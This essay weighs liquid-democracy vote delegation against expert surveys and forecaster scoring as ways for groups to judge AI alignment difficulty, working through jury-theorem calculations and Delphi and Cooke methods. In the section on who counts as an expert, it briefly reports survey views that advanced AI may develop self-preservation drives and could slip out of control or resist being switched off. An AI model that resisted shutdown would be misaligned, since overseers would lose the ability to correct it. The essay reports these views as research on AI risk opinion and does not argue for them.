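# Should collective judgments about AI risk be formed by delegating to trusted experts?

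## The question, and how vote delegation works

A group forms a collective judgment when it turns its members' separate opinions into one answer, as juries do about guilt and scientific panels do about the climate. A growing number of people now have to judge together how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are to cause a catastrophe, and what it would take to prevent one. Much of the dispute concerns alignment difficulty, which means how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Specialists disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero.

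People who lack the time or knowledge to judge such a question could hand their vote to someone whose judgment they trust. Computer scientists, economists and political theorists have studied this arrangement for years, mostly under the name liquid democracy. Nobody seems to have published a trial of it on the question of how difficult AI alignment is, so most of the evidence for how well it would work there comes from laboratory tasks and online platforms that dealt with other topics.

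### One judgment from many people

Suppose a charitable foundation must decide how much of its budget to spend on alignment research. It can ask about a hundred staff, advisers and past grantees, who all have opinions, though few have studied the matter closely. A laboratory deciding whether to train a larger model is in much the same position, as is a public body drafting rules for licensing one, and all three need a single number or a yes-or-no answer.

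A member's private belief, the group's stated judgment, and the group's action are separate things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* illustrates part of this distinction with a court, where the jury's verdict expresses a belief about guilt and the court's ruling is an act, to convict or acquit. Likewise, the foundation could consistently state that present alignment methods will probably suffice, at 60%, and still spend heavily because of the other 40%, since the severity of a failure matters to the spending but doesn't affect how likely the failure is. A member's private belief can also differ from the group's stated judgment, because a member who delegates a vote on alignment changes what the group states but may keep the same belief.

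The group can reach the stated judgment in roughly three ways. Members can delegate, with those who feel unsure passing their vote to someone they trust. The group can turn to experts, by surveying recognised specialists or by scoring forecasters on past questions and giving most weight to those who did well. Or it can ask every member for an independent impression, meaning what the person would believe from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think, and count all the answers equally. In practice the methods overlap. A member may well delegate to the forecaster with the best score, and an expert who answers a survey may be repeating a colleague's view.

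### How liquid democracy works

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person either casts their vote or passes it to anyone else, who may pass it on again. A delegator is someone who passes on a vote, and a delegate is someone who receives one. A final voter casts their vote instead of passing it on, and their weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own. Usage varies beyond these basics, and Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, found no standard definition of the term. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos surveyed 38 papers in *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (2026) and found that most of the mathematical models had been analysed in only two or three papers each.

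A hypothetical group of 101 people must judge whether current alignment methods will be enough for AI systems much more capable than today's.

Voters can delegate by topic. Ines, who knows about computer chips, casts her own votes on hardware and delegates her votes on alignment to Tomas, a colleague in machine learning. LiquidFeedback, a program that implements liquid democracy, lets a user set a default delegate for a whole policy area and then name somebody else for one question within it. Grossi and colleagues think this saves effort, since a participant can delegate a broad area once and refine the choice later.

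Delegated votes can be passed on again. Tomas has not kept up with alignment research, so he passes his vote and Ines's to Ruth, who works on alignment full time. Ruth then votes with a weight of three, while Tomas has a weight of zero, however many people picked him. Ines may never have heard of Ruth, which is a strength if Tomas knows whom to ask and a weakness if he does not. The final voters' weights add up to 101 as long as no vote is lost. Nobody's vote counts twice, and in that sense, as *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) puts it, the principle of one person, one vote survives.

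A delegator can also take the vote back at any moment. In the version that *Power in Liquid Democracy* describes, casting a direct vote suspends the delegation. If Ines votes herself, Ruth's weight drops to two. If Tomas votes himself, he keeps Ines's vote as well as his own, and Ruth's weight drops to one. Recall makes delegation a much smaller commitment than electing someone for four years, but it requires attention. Ines can overrule Ruth only if she finds out how Ruth means to vote and has a view of her own, and she delegated to avoid that work.

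Delegations can form a cycle. If Ruth, busy that week, names Ines as her delegate, three votes are caught in a cycle and nobody casts them. Much of the academic literature treats such cycles as a defect to eliminate. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) takes up the view of LiquidFeedback's developers that cycles are mostly harmless. In the paper's model, each voter can name a default delegate, who is used only if the voter does not vote. An absent person's vote passes along the chain until it reaches someone who does vote, so the votes in a cycle are lost only when everyone in the cycle stays away. In the paper's example, A names B, B names C, and C names A; D and E name each other; and F names nobody. If only A and F vote, A has a weight of three, F has a weight of one, and the votes of D and E are lost.

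How often votes are lost depends on turnout. Brill and colleagues give A, B and C chances of voting of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so all three abstain with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 11%. D and E vote with chances of 0.3 and 0.1, so their two votes are lost 63% of the time. These figures assume that people abstain independently of one another. That assumption is generous, because a whole circle of friends might skip a hard technical question for the same reason.

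Some designs let a member divide a vote among several delegates. In the scheme from Bersetche's *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022), the shares add up to one and pass along the chains of delegation until they reach members who keep their whole vote. Shares stuck in a cycle count as zero. Ines could then give half her vote to Tomas and half to a sceptic she also respects, so a final voter's weight might not be a whole number.

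### Where the idea came from

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a form of vote transfer in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884). To avoid wasting votes when a candidate received more than he needed to win a seat, Dodgson suggested making each vote the "absolute property" of the candidate, who could use it, transfer it to another candidate or leave it unused. Voters could not transfer votes. Behrens (2017) adds in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* that Dodgson never mentioned transferring a vote more than once.

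The economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1967 that citizens could either represent themselves or pick a representative, whose voting weight would equal the number of people who had picked him. Two years later James C. Miller added the choice of voting or delegating issue by issue. He imagined a computer terminal in every home and voters who could dismiss their representatives from one hour to the next. In 2002 Ford described letting representatives pass the votes they held to someone else. In 2009 Behrens and three colleagues presented LiquidFeedback, working software that combined these features, while Germany's Pirate Party was promoting the idea.

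Dodgson, Tullock and Miller wanted fairer or more direct representation, which had little to do with finding out facts. James Green-Armytage made the argument from expertise more plainly in a 2004 proposal, which Behrens quotes. On an ecological issue, a voter could choose an ecologist as proxy, and voters who don't know an ecologist may have proxies who do. Grossi and colleagues now sort the models by whether voters are looking for an underlying truth or only combining their preferences. Judging how hard alignment is mostly involves looking for a truth, and the basic mathematical result about that is older than any of these proposals.

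### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published that result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns direct voting, in which everyone casts one vote and the majority decides, on a question with two possible answers of which one is correct. It needs two assumptions:

- **Competence above one half.** Competence is the probability that a person judges a yes-or-no question correctly. Condorcet took it to be the same for every voter and greater than 0.5.
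- **Independence.** Learning that one voter is right gives no information about whether another voter is right.

If both hold, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted towards the truth. A few tosses may mislead, but over many tosses the true side will almost certainly come up more often.

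In the invented group of 101 members, a majority takes 51 votes. At a competence of 0.6, about 61 members will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls some two standard deviations below that average, which is rare. Adding up the chances of each number of correct votes from 51 to 101 gives the majority about a 98% chance of being right. At a competence of 0.55, that chance is about 84%. This small drop in individual competence raises the group's error rate from about one in fifty to about one in six.

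When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time, and Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, points out that a wrong decision becomes almost certain as more voters join. Even intelligent voters could do this badly on a question where the obvious evidence is misleading, and nobody weighing that evidence can tell whether alignment is such a question.

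The theorem also implies that delegation can make a group less accurate. Suppose the 101 members all have a competence of 0.6 and judge independently, and 90 of them delegate to the other 11, who end up with nearly equal weights. The outcome then depends on 11 judgments instead of 101, and the chance of a correct majority falls from 98% to about 75%. To get back to 98%, the 11 final voters would each need a competence of roughly 0.78. Delegation discards the delegators' own judgments, so the delegates have to be much more competent than the people who chose them to make up for the loss.

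That comparison makes direct voting look better than it is because it assumes the 101 members form their opinions independently. People who have read the same papers and heard the same speakers hold correlated opinions, which tend to be right or wrong together. A hundred such opinions carry less information than a hundred independent ones.

### When the judgment is a probability

Liquid democracy was developed for yes-or-no votes on proposals, but a foundation weighing AI risk will often want a probability. The same way of counting delegated votes works for forecasts. Each final voter states a probability, and the group takes the average, weighting each forecast by the number of votes that person carries.

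Say that delegation in the group of 101 leaves three final voters, who give the following chances that present alignment methods will suffice.

| Final voter | Weight | Forecast | Weight × forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50 | 70% | 35.0 |
| Omar | 30 | 40% | 12.0 |
| Lena | 21 | 20% | 4.2 |
| Total | 101 | | 51.2 |

Dividing 51.2 by 101 gives a group forecast of about 51%. A plain average of the three forecasts would be 43%, so the delegators have moved the answer by eight points without making forecasts of their own. The group would get the same result if all 98 delegators had copied their final voter's forecast and the 101 answers had been averaged equally. Everyone can see the weights in a delegation system, but nobody records them when people copy one another in a survey.

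The choice of summary also matters. If the same three people vote "yes" when their forecast is above one half and "no" otherwise, "no" wins by 51 votes to 50, although the average is slightly on the side of "yes". The median, the middle of the 101 answers when they are put in order, is Omar's 40%. The gap between the average and the median can be larger for AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Both figures are correct, but a minority with high estimates raises the mean to about three times the median.

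There is also a jury theorem for averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the plain average of a group's estimates converges on the true value as the group grows, provided the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are right on average. It calls the last condition suspicious, since whole groups do lean one way. For an event that will happen once or never, it is also not obvious what the true probability would be.

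Plain averaging gives every member the same weight, which is seldom the most accurate rule for yes-or-no questions when voters judge independently. The best rule in that case gives more weight to more competent voters and negative weight to anyone more likely to be wrong than right. Delegation instead weights people by how many others trust them, directly or through a chain. Most of the case for delegation therefore depends on whether people tend to trust those who are more competent, which is an empirical question.

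### Why AI risk is a hard case

Weather forecasters and the people who rely on them learn by the next evening whether a forecast was right, but nobody will learn soon whether alignment methods suffice for systems that do not exist yet. Ines therefore has a list of Ruth's past successes only on neighbouring questions. The answer may stay unclear even later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for questions that all the available evidence, and perhaps all future evidence, leaves open. Ten quiet years with very capable systems might mean that the methods worked, or that the systems had not yet met the situation in which the methods would fail. A failure would show that the methods were insufficient, but too late to help anyone choose delegates by their record.

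People also dispute what the question is, including how capable "much more capable" means and what would count as sufficing. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for his respondents as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and he notes that answers in earlier surveys shifted with the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the researchers in the 2023 survey with the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a question adapted from that survey. The audience's median estimate before the event was around 50%, while the researchers' was 5%. The audience had chosen to come, their question had an added qualification, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and they answered after more than two years of further AI progress. Nobody can say how much of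 the gap each of these differences explains.

Two members of the invented group could therefore vote on opposite sides while expecting exactly the same events. More specific wording helps, but it can also lead competent people to reject a true claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, most competent people will say no, because the evidence fits nearby figures just as well. A question about alignment that names a year, a type of system and a level of damage can have the same problem.

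Judgments about AI risk also involve values. Some of the statements in Field's survey are factual, such as the prediction that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, with which 51% of his respondents agreed. Others concern what people ought to do, such as the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with which 77% agreed. The claim that people generally overstate those risks combines facts and values, because it depends partly on how much risk is worth worrying about. "Suffice" combines them too. Two members with identical forecasts could vote differently because one might accept a 1% chance of disaster from a new system and the other only one in a million.

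Jury theorems apply only if some fact makes one answer correct before anyone votes. Where there is no such fact, Strnad observes, voting combines preferences instead of information, and a 98% chance of being right no longer has a clear meaning. This matters especially for delegation, because a vote on whether the methods suffice involves both a forecast and a preference about risk. Ines may trust Ruth's knowledge of alignment but not share her appetite for risk, and with a single vote she can't delegate the forecast and keep the decision about risk for herself. The obvious fix is to delegate the forecast, then let every member vote on how much risk is acceptable. Topic-by-topic delegation already allows this if whoever drafts the questions separates the two.

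Even on the factual part, it is hard to say who the experts are. Field surveyed 111 people with training or published work in machine learning, and 63% of them had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Opinions fell into two groups. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to know less of the safety literature and to think that people overstate the risks. Those who saw future AI as an agent that could slip out of control knew that literature better but were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. On a five-point scale of agreement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. The exact figures deserve little weight, because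 the sample was small, only about a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The pattern is still a problem for someone in Ines's position, who will probably get a different answer from a machine-learning professor than from a safety researcher. Before she can delegate, she has to decide which kind of knowledge counts, and that decision is a good part of the question she hoped to hand over.

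## The case for delegating to trusted experts

Ines's position is common. Most of what anybody believes rests on other people's work. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with examples from his own life. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor, and he has no evidence for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to collect it for all of them.

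### Relying on what others know

Hardwig answers that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having evidence for it. If Ines has good reasons to think that Ruth has good reasons to believe that alignment methods will fall short, Ines has good reasons to believe it too. This holds even if Ines has not done the research, could not learn to do it, and would not understand Ruth's explanation. Hardwig thinks that anyone who denies this must call most beliefs in a complex society irrational and accept that people become less rational as their society learns more. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

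Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised physical theory, as the result might require. An expert is a layperson about most of their own field, and Ruth presumably takes much of what she knows about alignment on trust.

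Hardwig also allows for chains. A patient who needs a heart specialist can ask the family doctor whom to see, just as Ines relies on Tomas to find Ruth. But he requires the chain to end with somebody who has the evidence. The rules of liquid democracy can't enforce this, since the final voter need not have looked into the question.

Hardwig makes two exceptions that are important for AI. First, a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to peer pressure. This exception will come up often, because many of the people who know the most about advanced AI systems work for the companies that sell them. Second, when experts disagree, a rational layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, settle the matter on a basis that they admit is not rational. AI risk looks like such a case because specialists disagree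 so widely, and a foundation with a budget to allocate cannot suspend belief for long. Hardwig's argument therefore supports deferring to experts in general much better than it supports picking one side's expert on alignment.

Later philosophers have accepted that laypeople depend on experts but disputed the details. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the claim that the layperson has no evidence, which makes deference look less paradoxical but just as necessary. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts should still aim to think for themselves. That seems right for delegation too. If Ruth merely repeats a famous colleague's view, all the votes that reach her will reflect that colleague's judgment, and nobody who delegated to her will know it.

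### Epistemic modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further than Hardwig. It defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, in which you give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge, and much less than an expert's. Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After discussing a tree at length, Adam still thinks it 80% likely to be an oak, while Beatrice thinks it 40% likely. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them and would settle on 60%. Over thousands of similar disputes, this policy would produce smaller errors than siding with Adam or with Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice know as much about each other's reliability as the outsider does, so Lewis thinks they should also move to 60%. If Adam then raises his estimate again because he finds the shape of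 the leaves convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already part of his 80%.

When one judge is much better than the other, both should end up close to the better judge's view, not at the midpoint. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, checking the sundial adds practically no information about the time.

Lewis answers the objection that experts are often wrong by arguing that a critic must also be better than the experts, and that most criticisms of experts apply to the critic too. For example, a member of the foundation might distrust alignment researchers because people who were already worried about AI are more likely to enter the field. That worry is fair, but selection also affected what the member reads and who their friends are, and the researchers still know the subject better.

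Modesty is harder to apply when it is unclear who the experts are. Asked in the early 1940s whether enormously more powerful explosives were possible, specialists in explosives would have said no and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Expertise can also be uneven within a discipline. Lewis notes that public health experts generally know a lot about smoking but much less about nicotine. Field's machine-learning researchers, many of whom had barely heard of the alignment problem, may be in a similar position. Lewis suggests checking whether one group of specialists has adopted the other's view after talking to them, but he concedes that such enquiries start to resemble investigating the question itself. If the experts remain divided, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

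Modesty is a weaker argument for delegation than it first appears, because a modest person would spread their trust over many informed people and end up uncertain, while someone who delegates in the usual way gives a whole vote to one person. Lewis also separates what a person believes "by my lights" from what they believe after taking everyone else into account, and he thinks the unadjusted belief is usually more useful to publish. If people publish only adjusted beliefs, others will count the same original opinions several times. Someone could follow Lewis by deferring to experts in their own decisions while giving the group their unadjusted belief.

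Lewis wrote the essay partly to complain about two communities with a long interest in AI risk: effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, and rationalists, who try to reason better. He thought they had too little respect for outside specialists and deferred almost slavishly to a few "thought leaders" of their own. Such a group could adopt liquid democracy and delegate heavily without becoming any more modest in Lewis's sense.

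### From deference to delegation

Delegation has an advantage over an ordinary survey of experts because it draws on what members know about one another, which a survey organiser doesn't know. People have seen whether their colleagues admit mistakes and check claims before repeating them. Few of them could assess a paper on alignment, but many could name somebody who can, and passing votes from person to person uses this scattered knowledge. Delegation also suits a subject in which competence is uneven, since members can choose different delegates for different topics.

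Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, credit Blum and Zuber (2016) with the two main arguments of principle for liquid democracy. The first is that when a question has a correct answer, voters can improve the decision by delegating to better-informed people. The second is that delegation is more equal than electing representatives, because it doesn't divide people into a few who vote on policy and a majority who can only elect them. The equality argument is secondary for a group that wants an accurate forecast, though equality may determine whether members accept the result.

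The argument from accuracy needs more care. Condorcet's theorem implies that copying a better judge improves one person's beliefs, but that a group loses the accuracy gained from combining many independent judgments if everyone does this.

### How much weight an expert should have

In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush worked out the ideal weights for votes on a yes-or-no question when people judge independently. Suppose that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. A vote from someone who is right with probability p then multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p is 0.6 and 9 when p is 0.9. Because the judgments are independent, the factors for votes on the same side multiply, and the group should choose the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so the group can get the same result from a weighted vote in which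 each person's weight is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Competence | Factor p/(1 − p) | Ideal weight, if a voter at 0.6 counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 99.0 | 11.3 |

The weights rise with accuracy, slowly at first and then steeply, and someone who is guessing gets no weight. An expert who is right 90% of the time deserves more than five times the weight of a member who is right 60% of the time, but not a hundred times.

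Suppose a committee of five has one member, Ruth, with a competence of 0.9 and four members with a competence of 0.6 each. Ruth's factor of 9 exceeds the other four's combined factor of about 5.1, so the committee should follow her even when everyone else disagrees. Under direct voting, she has one vote in five and the committee is right 78.6% of the time. If the other four delegate to her, the committee is right whenever she is, which is 90% of the time.

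The result changes if Ruth's competence is 0.7, which gives her a factor of 2.33. This is slightly more than the combined factor of two ordinary members (2.25) and well below that of three (3.38), so she should be able to outvote two of them but not three.

| Members who delegate to Ruth | Ruth's weight | Committee right, Ruth at 0.7 | Committee right, Ruth at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 71.7% | 78.6% |
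| One | 2 | 72.0% | 86.4% |
| Two or more | 3 to 5 | 70.0% | 90.0% |

One delegation helps very slightly, but a second does harm. Suppose Tomas has already delegated to Ruth and Ines is considering doing the same. Her choice changes the outcome only if she and the other two remaining members all disagree with Ruth, because otherwise Ruth's side wins whatever Ines does. When three people who are each right with probability 0.6 all disagree with one who is right with probability 0.7, the three are right about 59% of the time. Ines should therefore keep her vote, even though Ruth is a better judge than she is.

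The best amount of delegation therefore depends on how much more competent Ruth is than the other members. If they are each right 60% of the time, one delegation helps only if Ruth is right more than about 69% of the time, and she should decide alone only if she is right more than about 77% of the time. If Ruth is right 70% of the time, the committee would be right 72.1% of the time with ideal weights and 72.0% with a single delegation. The remaining question is whether members can find the right number of delegations without anyone assigning them.

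That becomes harder in larger groups. Dhillon and colleagues prove that, with one expert and equally competent other members, the best number of delegations has an upper limit that does not rise with group size. If Ruth has a 90% chance of being right and the other 100 members each have a 60% chance, only four of them should delegate to her. This raises the group's chance of a correct answer from about 98% to nearly 99%. If all 100 delegate, the group's chance falls to 90%, or to 70% if they have overestimated Ruth and she is right only 70% of the time. These figures again assume independent judgments.

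### Why some delegation can always help

The committee's four ordinary members were equally competent, but in most groups some people know very little about the question, and almost nothing is lost when they give up their votes. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) prove a general result that depends on this.

In their model, everyone wants the group to find the correct answer, and people judge independently. The group has one or more experts, and everybody knows who they are and how competent they are. It also has at least two non-experts, whose competence can lie anywhere between one half and the experts' level. Each non-expert knows their own competence but not that of the other non-experts. Non-experts either vote or delegate, and a delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert. The theorem states that every finite group of this kind has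 an equilibrium with some delegation in which the group is more likely to be right than under direct voting. An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own.

The proof starts from the fact that all members have the same aim. Mooers and colleagues show that, among rules that treat all members of the same kind alike, there is a best arrangement of voting and delegating, meaning one that gives the group its highest chance of being right. This arrangement is an equilibrium because if one member could do better by changing their choice, the whole group would do better too, and the arrangement would not have been the best.

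It remains to show that direct voting is not an equilibrium. Suppose all five committee members vote. Ruth's accuracy is 0.7, Ines's is barely above 0.5, and the other three average 0.6. Ines's vote matters only if the other four split two against two, with Ruth and one ordinary member against two ordinary members. One ordinary member on each side cancels out, which leaves Ruth against one person at 0.6, so Ruth's side is right about 61% of the time. Ines's own opinion is right only slightly more than half the time, so she should delegate. Because she would want to change her choice, direct voting is not an equilibrium and therefore cannot be the best arrangement. The best arrangement must involve delegation and be strictly more accurate than direct voting.

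The argument depends on some members knowing next to nothing, as Ines does. Mooers and colleagues point out that if even the weakest member is fairly competent compared with a single expert, delegation may offer no improvement. In the committee of five, that happens when the others all have a competence of 0.6 and Ruth's is below about 0.69. For alignment, it is easy to accept that some members know next to nothing, but much harder to accept that everyone knows who the experts are, given the split that Field found.

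The gains are also small. Across the numerical cases that Mooers and colleagues tried, the best equilibrium usually made correct decisions 1 to 3% more often than direct voting. In a committee of five, with one expert who is right 70% of the time and others spread evenly between 50% and 70%, direct voting is right 71.7% of the time and the best equilibrium 73.1%. In that equilibrium, non-experts delegate only if they are right less than 54.3% of the time, which is true of about one in five. With fifteen members and three experts, accuracy rises from 83.2% to 84.3%. A large gain requires experts who are far better than everyone else. When Mooers and colleagues raised the expert's accuracy in the committee of five to 90% and left the others unchanged, the gain was 14%.

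The theorem proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that a group will reach it. The same committee of five has another equilibrium, in which everyone delegates to the expert and the group is right 70% of the time, less often than under direct voting. No member can fix this alone, because taking back one vote doesn't change the outcome. In laboratory experiments, Mooers and colleagues told participants who the experts were, and participants delegated two to three times as often as the good equilibrium requires.

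Letting people abstain is a simpler way than delegation to reduce the influence of poorly informed voters. Mooers and colleagues find that neither method is always better. At its best, abstention is right 72.4% of the time in their committee of five, a little less often than delegation, and 84.9% of the time in their group of fifteen, a little more often. Abstention lacks delegation's guarantee of beating direct voting, but it never gives anyone more than one vote. A group that mainly wants to stop uninformed members from guessing about alignment could get much of the benefit of delegation by inviting them to abstain.

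### Mixed competence and partisan voters

Real groups also contain experts of differing quality, and partisans who want the same side to win whatever the evidence. Dhillon and colleagues include both in their model, where all the other voters want the correct answer. They compare liquid democracy with direct voting that allows abstention, and with a system in which voters can choose only from a fixed set of representatives. At its best equilibrium, liquid democracy is at least as accurate as either alternative for groups of any size, even when nobody can tell who is well informed and who is a partisan. This is because voters who have the option to delegate can still achieve anything they could achieve under the other systems.

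Uninformed voters can make a majority vote more accurate. In one of the paper's examples, four experts are right 80%, 70%, 65% and 60% of the time, and a fifth voter knows nothing about the question. If the fifth voter guesses or abstains, the majority is right 77.0% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. If the fifth voter delegates to the best expert, the majority is right 82.1% of the time, and its decisions match those from weighting the four experts' opinions ideally. Delegating loses no information because the fifth voter had none. Uninformed voters can also cancel out partisans whose leanings are public by voting for the side with fewer partisans, though this takes more coordination than most groups could manage.

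Delegation can even help against a partisan whose leaning is secret. In a simplified version of another example from the paper, Ines and Tomas each have an even chance of knowing the answer or knowing nothing, and neither can tell which is true of the other. The third voter is a partisan who is equally likely to favour either side. If nobody delegates, the group is right 75% of the time, because an informed voter and the partisan may cancel out and leave the decision to a guess. If Ines and Tomas instead delegate to each other whenever they know nothing, the correct answer gets at least two of the three votes when either of them is informed. When neither is informed, their delegations form a cycle and the partisan decides, which is no worse than guessing. Overall, the group is then right 87.5% of the time. This result depends partly on the partisan being as likely to be right as wrong. If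 most of the partisans in a dispute about AI favoured the same side, an uninformed member who didn't know who the partisans were could easily delegate to one and add to that side's lead.

Dhillon and colleagues also find many bad equilibria, including some in which the least competent truth-seeking member decides everything. In one of their less extreme examples, eight voters with competence 0.6 and an expert with competence 0.7 delegate until four voters remain, the expert with a weight of three and the others with a weight of two each. No one can improve the result by acting alone, yet the group is right only 72.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% under direct voting. The best arrangement, a single delegation to the expert, would reach 75.9%. Perfect coordination would therefore add only 0.2 percentage points to the accuracy of direct voting, much less than the almost four points lost in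 this equilibrium.

The danger largely disappears if one truth-seeking member has more information, measured by ideal weight, than all the others combined. Delegating to that member is then the right choice whatever anyone else does, and nobody has to count delegations. In the committee of five, Ruth meets this condition if her accuracy is 0.9, since her ideal weight of 5.4 exceeds the other members' total of 4. In the group of 101, her weight would have to exceed 100, so she would have to be wrong less than once in a hundred million billion questions.

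## The case for surveying and scoring experts directly

Delegation works well only if the right number of people delegate, and nobody in the group controls how many do. A survey organiser avoids this problem by asking experts directly and deciding openly how much each answer counts. Members keep their votes, no expert gains influence by being well liked, and everyone can see how widely the experts disagree. However, the organiser gains a good deal of power by choosing the experts and their weights, which members of a liquid democracy would choose among themselves.

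### From many answers to one figure

The simplest method counts every expert equally and takes the mean or median of their estimates. Ruth, Omar and Lena said 70%, 40% and 20%, so the mean was 43%, compared with 51% under delegation.

In a Delphi study, the organiser collects anonymous estimates with written reasons, sends everyone a summary of both, and asks again. After a few rounds, the organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers. Suppose Lena, who estimated 20%, assumed that methods "suffice" only if no serious accident ever happens, while Ruth was thinking only of catastrophes. The written reasons would reveal the misunderstanding, and their next estimates would probably be closer. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the facts than about what the question means. Anonymity should also make experts more willing to change their minds and less likely to defer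 to a famous name, although their answers are no longer independent after the first round.

An organiser can also weight experts by their record. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Suppose Lena, whom few members chose as their delegate, has the best average score on past questions and Ruth has the worst. If Lena gets 60% of the weight, Omar 30% and Ruth 10%, the group's figure falls to 31%.

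Experts on rare disasters seldom have a long forecasting record. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for such cases, which analysts have used for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer seed questions about quantities that they don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low number that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle number that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. With ten seed questions, about nine true values should fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high numbers. Here are invented results for two experts, Lena and Ruth.

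| Where the true value fell | Expected in ten questions | Lena | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high number | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Lena's result is unremarkable, but Ruth's ranges were much too narrow, since six of the ten true values fell outside them. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Even if Ruth's information score were three times Lena's, Lena would get about 125 times Ruth's weight. If the organiser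 applied these weights to their forecasts about alignment, the result would be about 20%, which is practically Lena's own forecast.

Cooke's method can therefore concentrate influence as sharply as delegation does, but it assigns that influence by test scores. Such a test is hard to write for AI risk. Seed questions have to resemble the real question closely enough for a good score to indicate good judgment about it, and there are no questions with known answers about how alignment methods perform on systems far more capable than today's.

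### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study run with MIT. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. MIT's summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists risk managers from banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers among the panelists.

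The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw histograms of the panel's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons, and could revise their ratings. About 79% completed all three rounds. On most questions they rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

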